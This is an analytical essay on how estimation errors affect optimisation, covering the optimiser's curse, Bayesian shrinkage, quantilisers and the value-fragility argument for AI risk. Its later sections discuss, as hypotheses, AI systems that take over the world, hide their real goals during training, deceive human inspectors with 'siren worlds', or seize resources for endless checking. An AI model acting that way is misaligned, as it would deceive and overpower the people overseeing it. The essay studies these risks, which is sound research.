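The theorem also explains how much a controller must observe to hold a chaotic system steady. Each pinball collision multiplies the uncertainty by at least five, which adds at least log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits. A player whose nudges don't themselves reduce the uncertainty must gain at least that much information per collision to stop it growing. Touchette and Lloyd derive the corresponding requirement for the logistic map. A planner that keeps receiving modest amounts of information can therefore control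 a system it could never predict far ahead.

### Why one bit can be worth much more than one bit

The theorem limits the improvement in outcome to one bit per bit of observation only if the blind controller may start from whichever distribution suits it best, a condition readers can easily miss. *Proof Explained* describes a system with 32 possible states. If the controller names the current state correctly, the system moves to a fixed resting state. If it names the wrong one, the system jumps at random to one of the 31 others.

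Suppose the system starts in one of two non-resting states with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. A blind controller can do no better than name one of the two. It is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. A controller that observes the state always names it correctly, and the entropy falls to 0. One bit of observation therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds. B is 0, because a blind controller that starts with no uncertainty can keep the entropy at 0, and the sighted controller's reduction of 1 bit is within B + I.

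The theorem also covers only a single action, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. It measures how narrow the range of outcomes is, not how good they are. A controller that always sent trains the wrong way would reduce entropy as much as one that always sent them the right way.

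Replacing entropy with profit doesn't produce a useful limit either. The corresponding blind baseline would be the largest gain from any action in any starting state. No controller can average more than that, whatever it observes, so the information term is redundant.

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, asked how much more optimisation an agent can perform if it observes one more bit. He measured optimisation by giving the agent a randomly chosen goal and counting how many bits someone could learn about that goal from the outcome alone. He conjectured that each extra bit of observation would add at most one bit of optimisation, then found a counterexample.

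Suppose a machine will arrange a million switches in any pattern an agent requests, but only if the agent enters a 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, so it exerts about a billionth of a bit of control on average, while an agent that knows the password controls all million bits. Even one bit of knowledge can matter a lot. If a machine accepts a 1,000-bit instruction only when its last digit matches a hidden bit, it rejects half the instructions from an agent that doesn't know that bit. That agent can exert about 500 bits of control on average, compared with 999 for an agent that knows the bit.

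The password provides so much control only because someone had already built a machine that carries out the commands of whoever enters it, and the agent also has to know what the machine does. But the world contains many such systems, including bank accounts and computer networks. A planner whose forecasts are inaccurate on average could still have great influence if it knew a few facts of this kind. Without them, even a planner that could forecast almost everything else might achieve little. Accuracy across all options is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular agent can control.

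### Problems that are too hard to compute

A planner with all the relevant facts may still lack the time to find a good plan. A parcel company might have a long list of conditions, such as "van 1 starts early, or the north depot stays open, or route 7 runs on Sundays". Each condition has three parts, each about a different yes-or-no decision, and is met if at least one part is true. The problem of meeting as many conditions as possible is called MAX-3SAT.

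If the company makes every decision by tossing a coin, each condition fails only when all three of its parts come out wrong, which happens one time in eight. Random decisions therefore satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee beating 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when some set of decisions would satisfy every condition.

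An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list. "P = NP" is the claim that whenever an algorithm can check a solution efficiently, some algorithm can also find one efficiently. Most computer scientists believe this is false, but nobody has proved it.

An algorithm that guarantees 87.5% of the best possible score guarantees 0% of the possible improvement over a random choice. The fraction depends on the starting point, as it did for the parcel company's profits. Håstad's theorem therefore rules out near-optimality in a strong sense, provided we want a guarantee for every possible list.

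The theorem applies to the worst case. Any efficient algorithm must do badly on some lists, but those lists may be rare or unlike anything a company would write. Finding the shortest route through a set of stops is also hard in the worst case, yet David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points, in a problem from computer chip manufacturing, and proved that no shorter one exists. Engineers routinely solve logical problems with very large numbers of variables when they check chip designs. Practical problems often have a structure that algorithms can use, and a planner can often change a problem that is too hard.

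Some problems are hard even in typical cases. Designers of encryption systems look for problems of this kind that nobody can solve efficiently. A superintelligence might be unable to solve them either, but it wouldn't need to if it could persuade someone to reveal the key.

These limits also apply to people. There is no good evidence that human brains can efficiently solve problems that computers can't. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, so we don't know exactly how close the best programs are to it, but they easily beat the best human players. A proof that a problem is hard tells us how close any planner can be sure of getting to the best solution. It doesn't tell us how far people are below that limit, or how much better than people a machine could be. (Whether an AI system would need near-optimal plans to overpower people is a separate question.)

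### How well do AI systems forecast events?

We can't tell from theory how close people are to the ceiling, so it makes sense to compare AI forecasts with the best human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, in which language models and people give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have seen the answers in their training data. The comparison group is *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions.

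The test uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The best language model in its results, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models already scored better than the typical member of the public. If the trend continued in a straight line, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

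Developers have released much stronger models since then, so those scores are a poor guide to the present gap. But even with current scores alone, we couldn't tell how much it is possible to improve on the superforecasters. A forecaster who knew the exact chance p of every event would still have an average Brier score of p(1 − p), because the events would remain uncertain. If every event had a true chance of either 9% or 91%, the best possible score would be about 0.082, and the superforecasters would already have reached it. If most of the events were predictable in principle, the best possible score would be close to 0, and it would be possible to do much better than the superforecasters did.

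Planning also requires predicting what would happen under each of several possible actions, including actions nobody has tried. These tests mostly leave that out. ForecastBench tests predictions of what will happen. A system could predict next year's parcel volumes better than any human and still misjudge the effect of the company closing a depot. But a system that can act and then correct itself may get good results with forecasts that would score badly on such a test.

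## Can an agent reduce its errors or allow for them?

In the normal model, the parcel program scores each plan once and has to live with the error. A real planner can often look again. If the errors in separate looks at a plan are independent, averaging k looks divides the variance of the error by k, and accuracy becomes

ρ = σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_E²/k)

Each extra look uses time that the program could have spent on another plan, so it has to trade breadth against care.

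### Breadth or care

Suppose the company can make a million evaluations, and that σ_V and σ_E are both £1 million. The table shows what it gets if it evaluates every plan the same number of times.

| Looks per plan | Plans compared | Accuracy | Profit of chosen plan (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.95 | 4.18 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.995 | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 3.24 |

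Giving each plan ten looks is close to the best even split. Up to ten, accuracy rises quickly, while the best plan on the list gets only slightly worse as the list shrinks. Beyond ten, more looks add almost no accuracy.

Judging each plan repeatedly matters more when judgement is poor. If the errors are ten times as large as the differences between plans, an agent that judges a million plans once each earns less than £0.5 million, while one that judges a thousand plans a thousand times each earns £3.09 million. That is within 5% of what a perfect judge would earn from the same thousand plans.

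Splitting the evaluations evenly still wastes most of them on plans that are obviously poor. Suppose the program instead evaluates 800,000 plans once each, keeps the 10,000 with the highest estimates, and uses its remaining 200,000 evaluations to assess each of those 20 more times. The plan it chooses is then worth about £4.7 million on average. This is within 4% of the £4.86 million that a perfect judge of a million plans would get, even though a single evaluation has an accuracy of only 0.71.

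Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after a gambler who has a limited number of plays in which to find the best of several slot machines. One common method plays every machine equally often, discards the worse half, and repeats with the rest. Engineers who compare designs by simulation use a related method, *optimal computing budget allocation*. It gives each design behind the current leader a number of simulation runs proportional to (noise / gap)², where the gap is the design's distance from the leader. If two designs are equally noisy and one is twice as far behind, it gets a quarter as many runs.

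A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends being hopeful while investigating and sceptical when deciding. The agent should put most of its effort into trying to show that the leading option is worse than it looks, then penalise any remaining uncertainty in the final choice.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

All of this depends on the errors being independent from one look to the next. If the program has no record of the bridge that will close in March, it will overestimate the same plans however often it runs the forecast. Let σ_B be the standard deviation of the part of the error that stays the same in every look. The variance of the error after k looks is then σ_B² + σ_E²/k, and accuracy can never exceed

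σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_B²)

Suppose half the variance of the error in a single look is of this lasting kind. One look at each of a million plans still earns £3.44 million, but ten looks at each of 100,000 plans now earn only £3.52 million, and a hundred looks at each of 10,000 earn £3.14 million, so most of the benefit of repeated looks is lost. Retesting the leading plans doesn't solve the problem either, because plans with a large lasting error in their favour keep passing. The company needs a different source of information, such as a driver who has seen the roadworks.

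Some facts can also be learned only by acting. The company can forecast the effects of closing a depot repeatedly, but it can permanently close the depot only once. A one-week trial would show a lot about delays but very little about whether the best drivers will have left for a rival by next summer.

### Correctable mistakes and final ones

How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. The researcher Ege Erdil distinguished between low and high stakes in a conversation with Ronny Fernandez about Grace's counterarguments, and credited the distinction to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. When the stakes are low, a system can make mistakes and learn from them. If an image generator produces a distorted face once in a million attempts, someone deletes the picture and the developers can use it to improve the model. But there may be no chance to recover from the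 first serious mistake when the stakes are high. Erdil concluded that a good average record can't limit the damage such a system might do.

If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster, an agent that takes a million actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one, even though its record would look excellent until then. But if the loss from any single error is capped, the error rate does limit the expected damage, so capping losses can be as useful as reducing errors.

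The distinction also applies to an agent's mistakes about its own objective. Suppose closing the depot is equally likely to gain the company £4 million or lose it £3 million. Closing it now is worth £0.5 million on average. If a £0.2 million study could settle the question first, the company would close the depot only if doing so was profitable, and would gain £1.8 million on average after the cost of the study. A competent agent therefore has a strong reason to investigate before it does anything irreversible. Once no useful studies remain, it has to decide using its current estimates.

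### Shrinking the estimates

An agent can still allow for errors that it cannot reduce. Smith and Winkler recommend what they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the analysts write down a *prior*, which describes how good they would expect the options to be and how much they would expect them to vary. They then use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate. When values and errors are both normal, the result is

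corrected estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

w = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

If all the errors have the same variance, w equals ρ² for every plan. In the normal model, this correction removed the program's disappointment without changing its choice.

If the prior is right, the corrected estimates don't suffer from the same problem as the originals, although one reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that they should, because they are only a new batch of estimates. The original estimates are correct on average over many imaginary studies of the same plan, whereas the corrected ones are correct on average over all the plans that would receive the same estimate. The program chooses by looking at estimates, which the correction has already taken into account.

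When some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction also changes which option the agent chooses. Adding 500 strange plans, whose errors were three times as large, to 500 familiar ones cut the parcel program's average profit from £2.15 million to about £0.96 million. For familiar plans, w is 1/2, and for strange ones it is 1/10. The correction therefore reduces a £3 million estimate to £1.5 million for a familiar plan, and a £9 million estimate to £0.9 million for a strange one. The program then nearly always picks a familiar plan, and its average profit returns to £2.15 million.

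Knowing the distribution of the errors can help too. Demski and Garrabrant describe options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and whose scores are each either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A score of 12 almost certainly means a true value of 2, and a score of −7 means a true value of 3. An agent that corrects the scores in this way removes nearly all the noise. They present this as a case where the Bayesian estimate leads to better choices. That is correct, but the gain is modest when there are many options. About half the options have scores that are too high, and an agent that takes the scores at face value picks the best of these. From a thousand options it gets an average true value of 3.04, against 3.24 for the agent that corrects the scores.

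The correction also changes what the theorems about heavy-tailed errors imply. In the example with one good plan in a million and Student-t errors, a program that always took the highest estimate did no better after a very long search than if it had picked at random. A program that used the true distribution of its errors would instead pick a plan with an estimate near £1.21 million, which is 34 times as likely as a random plan to be good. More generally, if an agent has the right prior and error model, and comparing options uses no resources, a longer list can't make it worse off on average, because it can always ignore the additions. The correction can't add information, though. With Laplace errors, the chance that the chosen plan is good stays near 17 in a million.

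### When the correction is itself wrong

Those results assume that the agent knows how its errors behave. The game with ten boxes of coins shows how much this can matter. The error in each of the nine unreliable labels is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. If a player expects these nine boxes to hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is about 49, and the player rightly takes the box that certainly holds 50. If the player instead assumes a standard deviation of 10, the corrected estimate is 54, and the player takes the wrong box.

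One remedy is to estimate the prior from the options themselves, using what statisticians call a *hierarchical* model. The variance of the nine labels is about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so the contents probably vary very little. By this estimate, the box marked 60 should hold about 49.4 coins, and the player narrowly makes the right choice. But nine labels are too few to estimate a variance well, and a slightly different set could have reversed the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also treats a hierarchical prior as only a partial remedy, and notes that some of the optimiser's bias remains whenever the assumed prior differs from the true one.

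The remaining bias grows with the number of plans searched. Suppose the parcel program uses an error standard deviation of £1 million when the true figure is £2 million. It then halves every estimate when it should divide by five. With a thousand plans, it predicts £3.62 million and gets £1.45 million. With a million plans, it predicts £5.44 million and gets £2.17 million.

An agent can also lose the improvement in its choices if its error model is wrong. In the example with 500 familiar and 500 strange plans, suppose the program thinks its forecast errors are 1.5 times as large for strange plans as for familiar ones, when they are actually three times as large. It then shrinks its estimates for the strange plans too little, still picks a strange plan nearly every time, and earns about £1 million, which is almost no more than it would earn without the correction.

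This is a serious difficulty because the company learns the size of its errors from its records, and it has the fewest records for strange plans. *AISC team report*, from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes the same argument in general terms. The best-looking actions usually lie far from those on which anyone has data, so the agent has to fall back on prior beliefs about how reliable its scores are, and such beliefs are notoriously hard to specify. Demski and Garrabrant add that the exact Bayesian answer often takes too much computation. They also doubt that a prior can account for the flaws in a proposal optimised to score well under that same prior. Demski had claimed that Bayesian methods defeat at least the regressional kind of Goodhart effect, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

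He was right to withdraw it as a general claim, but an imperfect correction can still be useful. In the coin game, any standard deviation below about 5.8 leads to the right box. In the delivery example, the program does fairly well once it assumes the strange errors are at least twice as large as the familiar ones, and it loses little by assuming they are five times as large.

An agent pursuing its own objective can also test its error model against results. If the company's strange plans keep earning less than their corrected estimates, the company can lower those estimates further. An agent optimising a proxy for human values gets no such feedback, because the only score it sees is the proxy. According to *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent uncertain about the true objective. The agent would then have a reason to allow for errors in the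 proxy, but its designers would have to supply a prior that gives enough weight to what people value.

### Choosing at random from the good options

An agent that doesn't trust its highest estimates need not choose the option with the highest one. A *quantiliser* starts with a trusted distribution over options, such as the plans that experienced dispatchers tend to draw up. It ranks them by estimate, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often a dispatcher would choose it. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

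The quantiliser comes with a guarantee about costs that its estimates leave out, and the proof takes two steps:

1. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted distribution produces option a. The quantiliser discards every option outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again sum to 1. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so its new probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.
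2. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, which is never negative. The expected hidden cost is Σ Q(a)c(a), which is therefore at most (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

Suppose one in 10,000 of a dispatcher's plans leads to a fatal crash that the forecasts leave out. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% of plans has at most a 1 in 100 chance of causing a crash, and the chance is that high only if all the deadly plans are in the top 1%. A program that always picks the top plan could cause a crash every time.

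The drawback is lower performance. The average profits below, before any hidden costs, assume that the dispatchers' plans follow the normal model with an accuracy of 0.71.

| Fraction kept | Average profit (£ million) | Expected hidden cost rises at most |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 1 times |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 100 times |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1,000 times |
| Top 1 in 650,000 | 3.44 | 650,000 times |

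The last row matches the profit from choosing the best of a million plans, but its guarantee is almost useless. For a fixed q, more computing does not help either, because the quantiliser never becomes more selective.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. An option can win only if it appears among the N samples, so choosing the best of 100 dispatchers' plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it would be from a single dispatcher. Choosing the best of 100 earns £1.77 million in the normal model, slightly less than the quantiliser with the same guarantee. A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only an average, so a few extremely improbable answers can still become enormously more likely.

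According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee requires a limit on how much *better* an option can be than its score suggests. Otherwise, large hidden benefits in some plans could offset large hidden costs in others, so the dispatchers' plans would look harmless on average even if the top 1% were all costly ones. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted distribution exactly has any guarantee.

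He also tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a deliberately flawed score. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on how far it leaned. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three and did badly on the real task, and the quantilisers beat it each time. At hopping, the most selective quantiliser also clearly beat a program that simply imitated the human demonstrations, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

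Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If the company quantilises each month's plan separately at 10%, a particular sequence of twelve monthly plans can become up to 10^12 times as likely as it was under the dispatchers. If a disaster requires exactly that sequence, the guarantee gives no useful protection. Quantilising whole-year plans keeps the factor at 10, but someone has to supply a trusted distribution over whole-year plans.

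Choosing that distribution is difficult in any case. Demski and Garrabrant ask where it would come from and how anyone would measure its average error. They also point out that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that quantilise. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will rarely hand a decision to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. According to a reply in the comments of a newsletter from the research group Forethought, how to train a quantiliser at all is an open problem.

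### Can an agent improve its own judgement?

An agent that can rewrite its own code might remove the source of its errors, but it has to choose the rewrites with its existing judgement. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how bad the results could be. They consider an agent that can earn a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and values a reward t steps away at γ^t times its full value, where γ is less than 1.

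Suppose the agent sometimes takes an action that is worse than the best one by up to ε, measured in present value. It might then accept a rewrite that does great harm later, because discounting makes the harm look small today. After t steps, the possible loss is

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

When ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the loss starts at 0.01 and by about step 67 can reach 10, which is everything the agent could have earned.

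An agent that always takes the best action according to slightly wrong beliefs can lose value, but no more than a similar agent that cannot rewrite itself. In this model, its possible loss does not grow over time, whereas the loss from careless choices can. These are worst cases, and they assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate in this way. The model also leaves out the protection an agent has if it tests each rewrite and can reverse it.

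### Endless checking

An agent that knows it makes mistakes might cause a different problem. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Even this modest target may be unsafe, because the AI can never be certain it has made the right number. It might have miscounted, or its memories might be false. If it values only success, checking again always seems better than stopping, so it might turn ever more of the planet's resources into equipment for checking.

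People don't behave like this, partly because they have other things to do. But having several goals may not stop an AI from doing so. An AI that wanted a designer suit, a handbag and a watch could get all three and then spend forever checking that none was fake.

A deadline works better, because if the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, no check after midnight can affect whether the AI succeeded. Asking for something "as soon as possible" may not have the same effect. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. But after delivering the milk, it might still check that it had done so.

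Another reply is that drastic checking has its own risks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the count is wrong, and each ordinary recount catches 90% of the remaining mistakes. After five recounts, the chance of an undetected mistake is one in ten million. If seizing the planet's resources had even a one-in-a-million chance of provoking people into destroying the paperclips, it would do more harm than good by the AI's own standard. This reply is stronger if the AI has to make a million paperclips every year, since a conflict now would also threaten next year's batch.

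Unlike the recounts in that example, false memories are not independent. An AI that distrusts its own senses gains nothing from using them again, so its doubt may never fall below some fixed level. It would still have a reason to look for new kinds of check, though not to repeat the same kind. Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if the AI can always find another informative check and carry it out at almost no risk to its goal.

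It also needs extremely fine judgement. An agent whose estimates are off by one part in a thousand cannot tell whether it is better to stop or to start a vast checking project that might raise the chance of success by one part in a trillion. The agent could still be dangerous, because if it compares enough projects, its errors may make a drastic one look best.

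## Does strong optimisation of a slightly wrong goal destroy what people value?

An agent that checks its work and allows for its errors gets better at pursuing its goal. Whether people benefit depends on the goal, and according to the value-fragility argument, a goal that is only nearly right isn't good enough. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets the argument out as a series of premises. He sees it in the background of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Here it is with his last premise split into steps 3 and 4:

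1. AI systems built with anything like current techniques will have goals that are not exactly right.
2. If a goal is not exactly right, the world that scores highest on it is almost worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take control of the world.
4. **It will then push the world close to the state that scores highest on its goal.**
5. The future will therefore be almost worthless to people.

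Limited accuracy casts doubt on step 4. An agent with imperfect judgement will end up with a world that scores lower than its ideal, and we can't infer from step 2 what such a world is like. If a world at 90% of the AI's best possible score is as bad for people as its ideal world, the AI's mistakes won't prevent the harm.

### Missing values and small errors

Yudkowsky supports step 2 with examples in which a value is missing altogether. In *Value is Fragile*, a mind that lacks only boredom repeats one perfect experience forever. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of important human qualities, and claims that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value.

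Grace replies that setting a component of human values to zero is not a small error. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that learn from photographs don't, and almost none of the computer-generated faces Grace looked at were obviously wrong. She thinks that leaving out boredom is a mistake people make when they write down human values from memory. Writing values down this way may have seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before machine learning became so good at copying complicated patterns.

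Grace also points out that people's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection, so a future shaped by slightly different values may be no worse than one shaped by another person's. She cannot think of a disastrous goal that is close enough to human values for an AI to learn it from a lot of training. But she accepts that an AI's goal could be very far from the intended one if the AI hid its real goal during training.

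A short proof shows when she is right. Suppose an AI's score for every possible world is within ε of that world's value to people, and the AI brings about a world whose score is within δ of the highest possible.

1. The AI's chosen world is worth at least its score minus ε.
2. Its score is at least the score of the world that is best for people, minus δ.
3. The score of that best world is at least its worth minus ε.

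People therefore lose at most 2ε + δ compared with the best possible world. If worlds range in worth from 0 to 100 and every score is correct to within one point, people lose at most two points under a perfect optimiser. In this case people should want the AI to be accurate, because a larger δ weakens the guarantee.

However, the proof requires the error to be small for *every* world, and training can only check a sample. The engineers' straight line was nearly right for every alloy they had tested, but it was wrong by 322 units for the one the program chose. A learned goal could leave out boredom in a similar way. Nobody in the training data has lived the same hour for a million years, so a model could score ordinary lives correctly and still fail to penalise such a future. It would probably learn a lot about boredom from what people have written, but it might not apply this to a case so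 unlike its training data.

### Would the most face-like image look like a face?

The generated faces did not impress Soares. He wanted to know whether the image a model rates as the *most* face-like would look human.

One commenter answered that face generators don't look for that image. Their developers train them to produce pictures resembling a collection of photographs, so each output is a sample from the range of plausible faces. The commenter argued that this remains true however much computing power the generator uses, and that future AI systems might work the same way.

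Others replied that sampling is not enough if the aim is to do better than people. Someone who wants a brilliant essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which would be a single word, or one word repeated over and over. To surpass human performance, developers generally use methods such as reinforcement learning, which push a system towards high scores, and these methods produce the failures Soares had in mind. For example, if engineers searched for the image that a face-recognising model scored highest, they would probably get something horrifying.

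The commenter who had defended the generators agreed, but said that people don't run such searches unless they want a horrifying picture. This is true, but one reason is that they know the search would fail. Developers of more powerful systems may not show the same restraint, since they may have a lot to gain from higher scores.

There are degrees of optimisation between sampling and maximising. According to one participant, some planning programs have a setting for how much weight to give the score, and turning it up produces plans that score higher but are less and less realistic. A moderate setting can still be very useful. If an accurate evaluator picks the best of a thousand plans of ordinary human quality, the result is better than all but about one human plan in 1,700, assuming quality is normally distributed. In the experiments with reward models, quality also usually rose before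 it fell as optimisation increased. So surpassing people requires some optimisation, but not necessarily as much as in Soares's challenge.

Ronny Fernandez and Ege Erdil discussed a further problem with the comparison. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, because looking right is nearly all that matters. They can't judge the state of the world so easily. Fernandez gave the example of guarding a diamond in a room, where everything may look fine to a human observer although the diamond has gone. If people train an AI by rating its results, it may learn to produce results that look good to them. Erdil added that he would *expect* a badly flawed model to draw convincing faces in ordinary use. The real test is whether anyone would trust its idea of a face enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser. (Erdil said he was less worried about AI catastrophe than Grace,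 but not because of her arguments.)

This difference weakens Grace's evidence, but it doesn't show that learned values will be bad. Her example of generated faces shows that machines can learn a complicated concept well enough to produce typical examples. It provides little evidence about the highest-scoring examples, or about concepts that people can't check by looking.

### Worlds that only look good

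Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes how a search could find a disastrous outcome when people can't check the result properly. In his example, an evil superintelligence can only propose future worlds for people to inspect. If they approve of one, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI would design a "siren world", which seems irresistibly attractive to the inspectors but contains terrible suffering in places they will never look. It could hide the suffering easily because the inspectors' tests are much simpler than a whole universe.

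Armstrong then removes the evil AI, but the siren worlds are still among the possible worlds, so a large enough search will find them. It will also find what he calls "marketing worlds", where everything serves to impress the inspector but nothing in particular is hidden. A truly good world is unlikely to impress the inspector more, because its inhabitants don't devote their lives to proving to an imaginary observer that they are happy.

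He recommends searching less, but recognises that this makes a good world harder to find. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a marketing world, but it is also unlikely to be good. He guesses that finding a good world would require comparing at least a trillion.

This conflict is less serious the rarer deceptive worlds are relative to good ones. Suppose that one world in a million is good, one in a trillion is deceptive, and the optimiser always picks a deceptive world if its search includes one. A search of ten million worlds will almost certainly include a good one, and has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a deceptive one. But if one world in a trillion is good and one in ten trillion is deceptive, a search large enough to have a 95% chance of including a good world has a 26% chance of including a deceptive one.

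Armstrong prefers a reader's suggestion to take the first acceptable world and stop. If only good and deceptive worlds pass the test, the chance of being deceived is then one in a million in the first case and 1 in 11 in the second, and it doesn't grow with the length of the search. He also proposes comparing only the futures that could follow from 25 real yes-or-no decisions. That leaves about 33 million worlds, which are much more likely than random ones to include something acceptable. This works only if none of those decisions would switch on an AI that is itself trying to impress the inspectors.

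The searcher in this thought experiment can describe whole futures accurately and chooses the one that most impresses an inspector, who is bad at judging them. One reader asked how anyone could have enough computing power to search through possible universes. Armstrong replied that people might instead ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its plan, then approve or reject the result. That requires far less searching, but an AI optimising for approval could still design the simulation to please them.

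### Does an agent try to fool itself?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees that it is hopeless to build an AI whose goal is a high score from an evaluator. He thinks this would fail even for simple goals such as making diamonds or petting dogs. But he denies that every capable agent works this way.

His example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work. At first he studies. As he gets cleverer, he notices flaws in her judgement, such as her crush on the gym teacher, which makes her rate any plan involving the gym more highly. If he became superintelligent, he would look for whatever words or symbols would make her give him the highest rating. In the other version, the boy cares about hard work itself. He has no reason to look for a plan that would merely trick his own judgement,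 because such a plan wouldn't involve much hard work.

Turner accepts that the second boy would probably follow such a plan if he thought of it and didn't see through it. The boy is protected because he is unlikely to think of it. Turner thinks that real agents consider relatively few plans, and that their values influence which ones they think of. He regards the textbook agent that scores every possible plan as a misleading ideal, because it is certain to find the plans that fool it.

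I think this is right about what agents want, but it doesn't remove the problem. The parcel program isn't designed to fool itself either, and it still picks overestimated plans because it compares so many. An agent like Turner's would have to keep its list of plans short or choose the entries well, and a short list limits what it can achieve.

Turner's argument is about errors an agent makes when judging its own objective. If he is right, a capable agent will get more of what it really cares about, which is bad for people if it cares about slightly the wrong things. His objection makes siren worlds a poor model of how an AI would choose its own plans, but it makes step 4 of the fragility argument more plausible. Turner himself says that a superintelligent agent's values would still matter.

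### An island with two uses for land

Fernandez suggested measuring the distance between two sets of values by imagining the universe remade according to each, then comparing the results by your own standards. He and Erdil agreed that the distance would be very large even between their own values. But this measure assumes perfect optimisation, so it doesn't cover agents that fall short of it.

In his earlier essay on value fragility, Carlsmith considered whether an agent might do the damage only as it goes from perhaps 90% of its potential score to 99.9999%. If so, rivals who held the agent below 90% would protect everyone else. He had trouble thinking of a compelling example, but a simple model provides one, as well as an example of the opposite.

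An AI controls an island with 100 km² of land. It values only electricity, which it produces by covering land with solar panels. The people on the island also need farmland, and 20 km² is just enough to feed them.

Suppose first that every square kilometre of panels is worth the same to the AI. If it stops at 90% of its best possible score, it leaves 10 km² of farmland, half of what people need. But an AI could also score 90% by covering the whole island with panels set at a poor angle. That would leave no farmland, because an AI that falls short by wasting resources doesn't leave those resources for people.

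Now suppose the AI has less and less use for electricity, so that each further 10 km² of panels is worth half as much to it as the previous 10. With x km² of panels, its score is

1 − 2^(−x/10)

The table shows how much farmland remains if the AI stops expanding when it reaches a given share of its best possible score. The panels work perfectly in both cases.

| Share of best possible score | Farmland left, constant returns (km²) | Farmland left, diminishing returns (km²) |
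|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 77 |
| 90% | 10 | 67 |
| 99% | 1 | 35 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With diminishing returns, people go hungry only if the AI gets above about 99.7% of its best possible score. The AI's ideal world is equally bad for people in both columns, so we can't tell from the ideal alone how dangerous an AI that falls short of it would be.

Even with diminishing returns, the AI gains a little from covering the last field, so the table doesn't show why it would stop. Suppose each square kilometre of panels also lowers its score by 0.1% of the best possible score, perhaps because the islanders fight back. With constant returns, each square kilometre still adds 1% before that loss, so the AI covers the whole island. With diminishing returns, it stops at about 61 km² and leaves 39 km² of farmland.

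Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as Carlsmith reports, that they expect an AI to have many preferences, at least one of which will probably be open-ended, so that the AI can always do slightly better with more matter and energy. On the island, an open-ended preference worth an extra 0.05% per square kilometre would make little difference. The cost is higher than that, so the AI would still leave 29 km². If the preference were worth 0.2%, the AI would cover everything. Carlsmith similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat taking over the world as effectively free. If it has costs or risks, a slight ambition may not be enough to motivate it.

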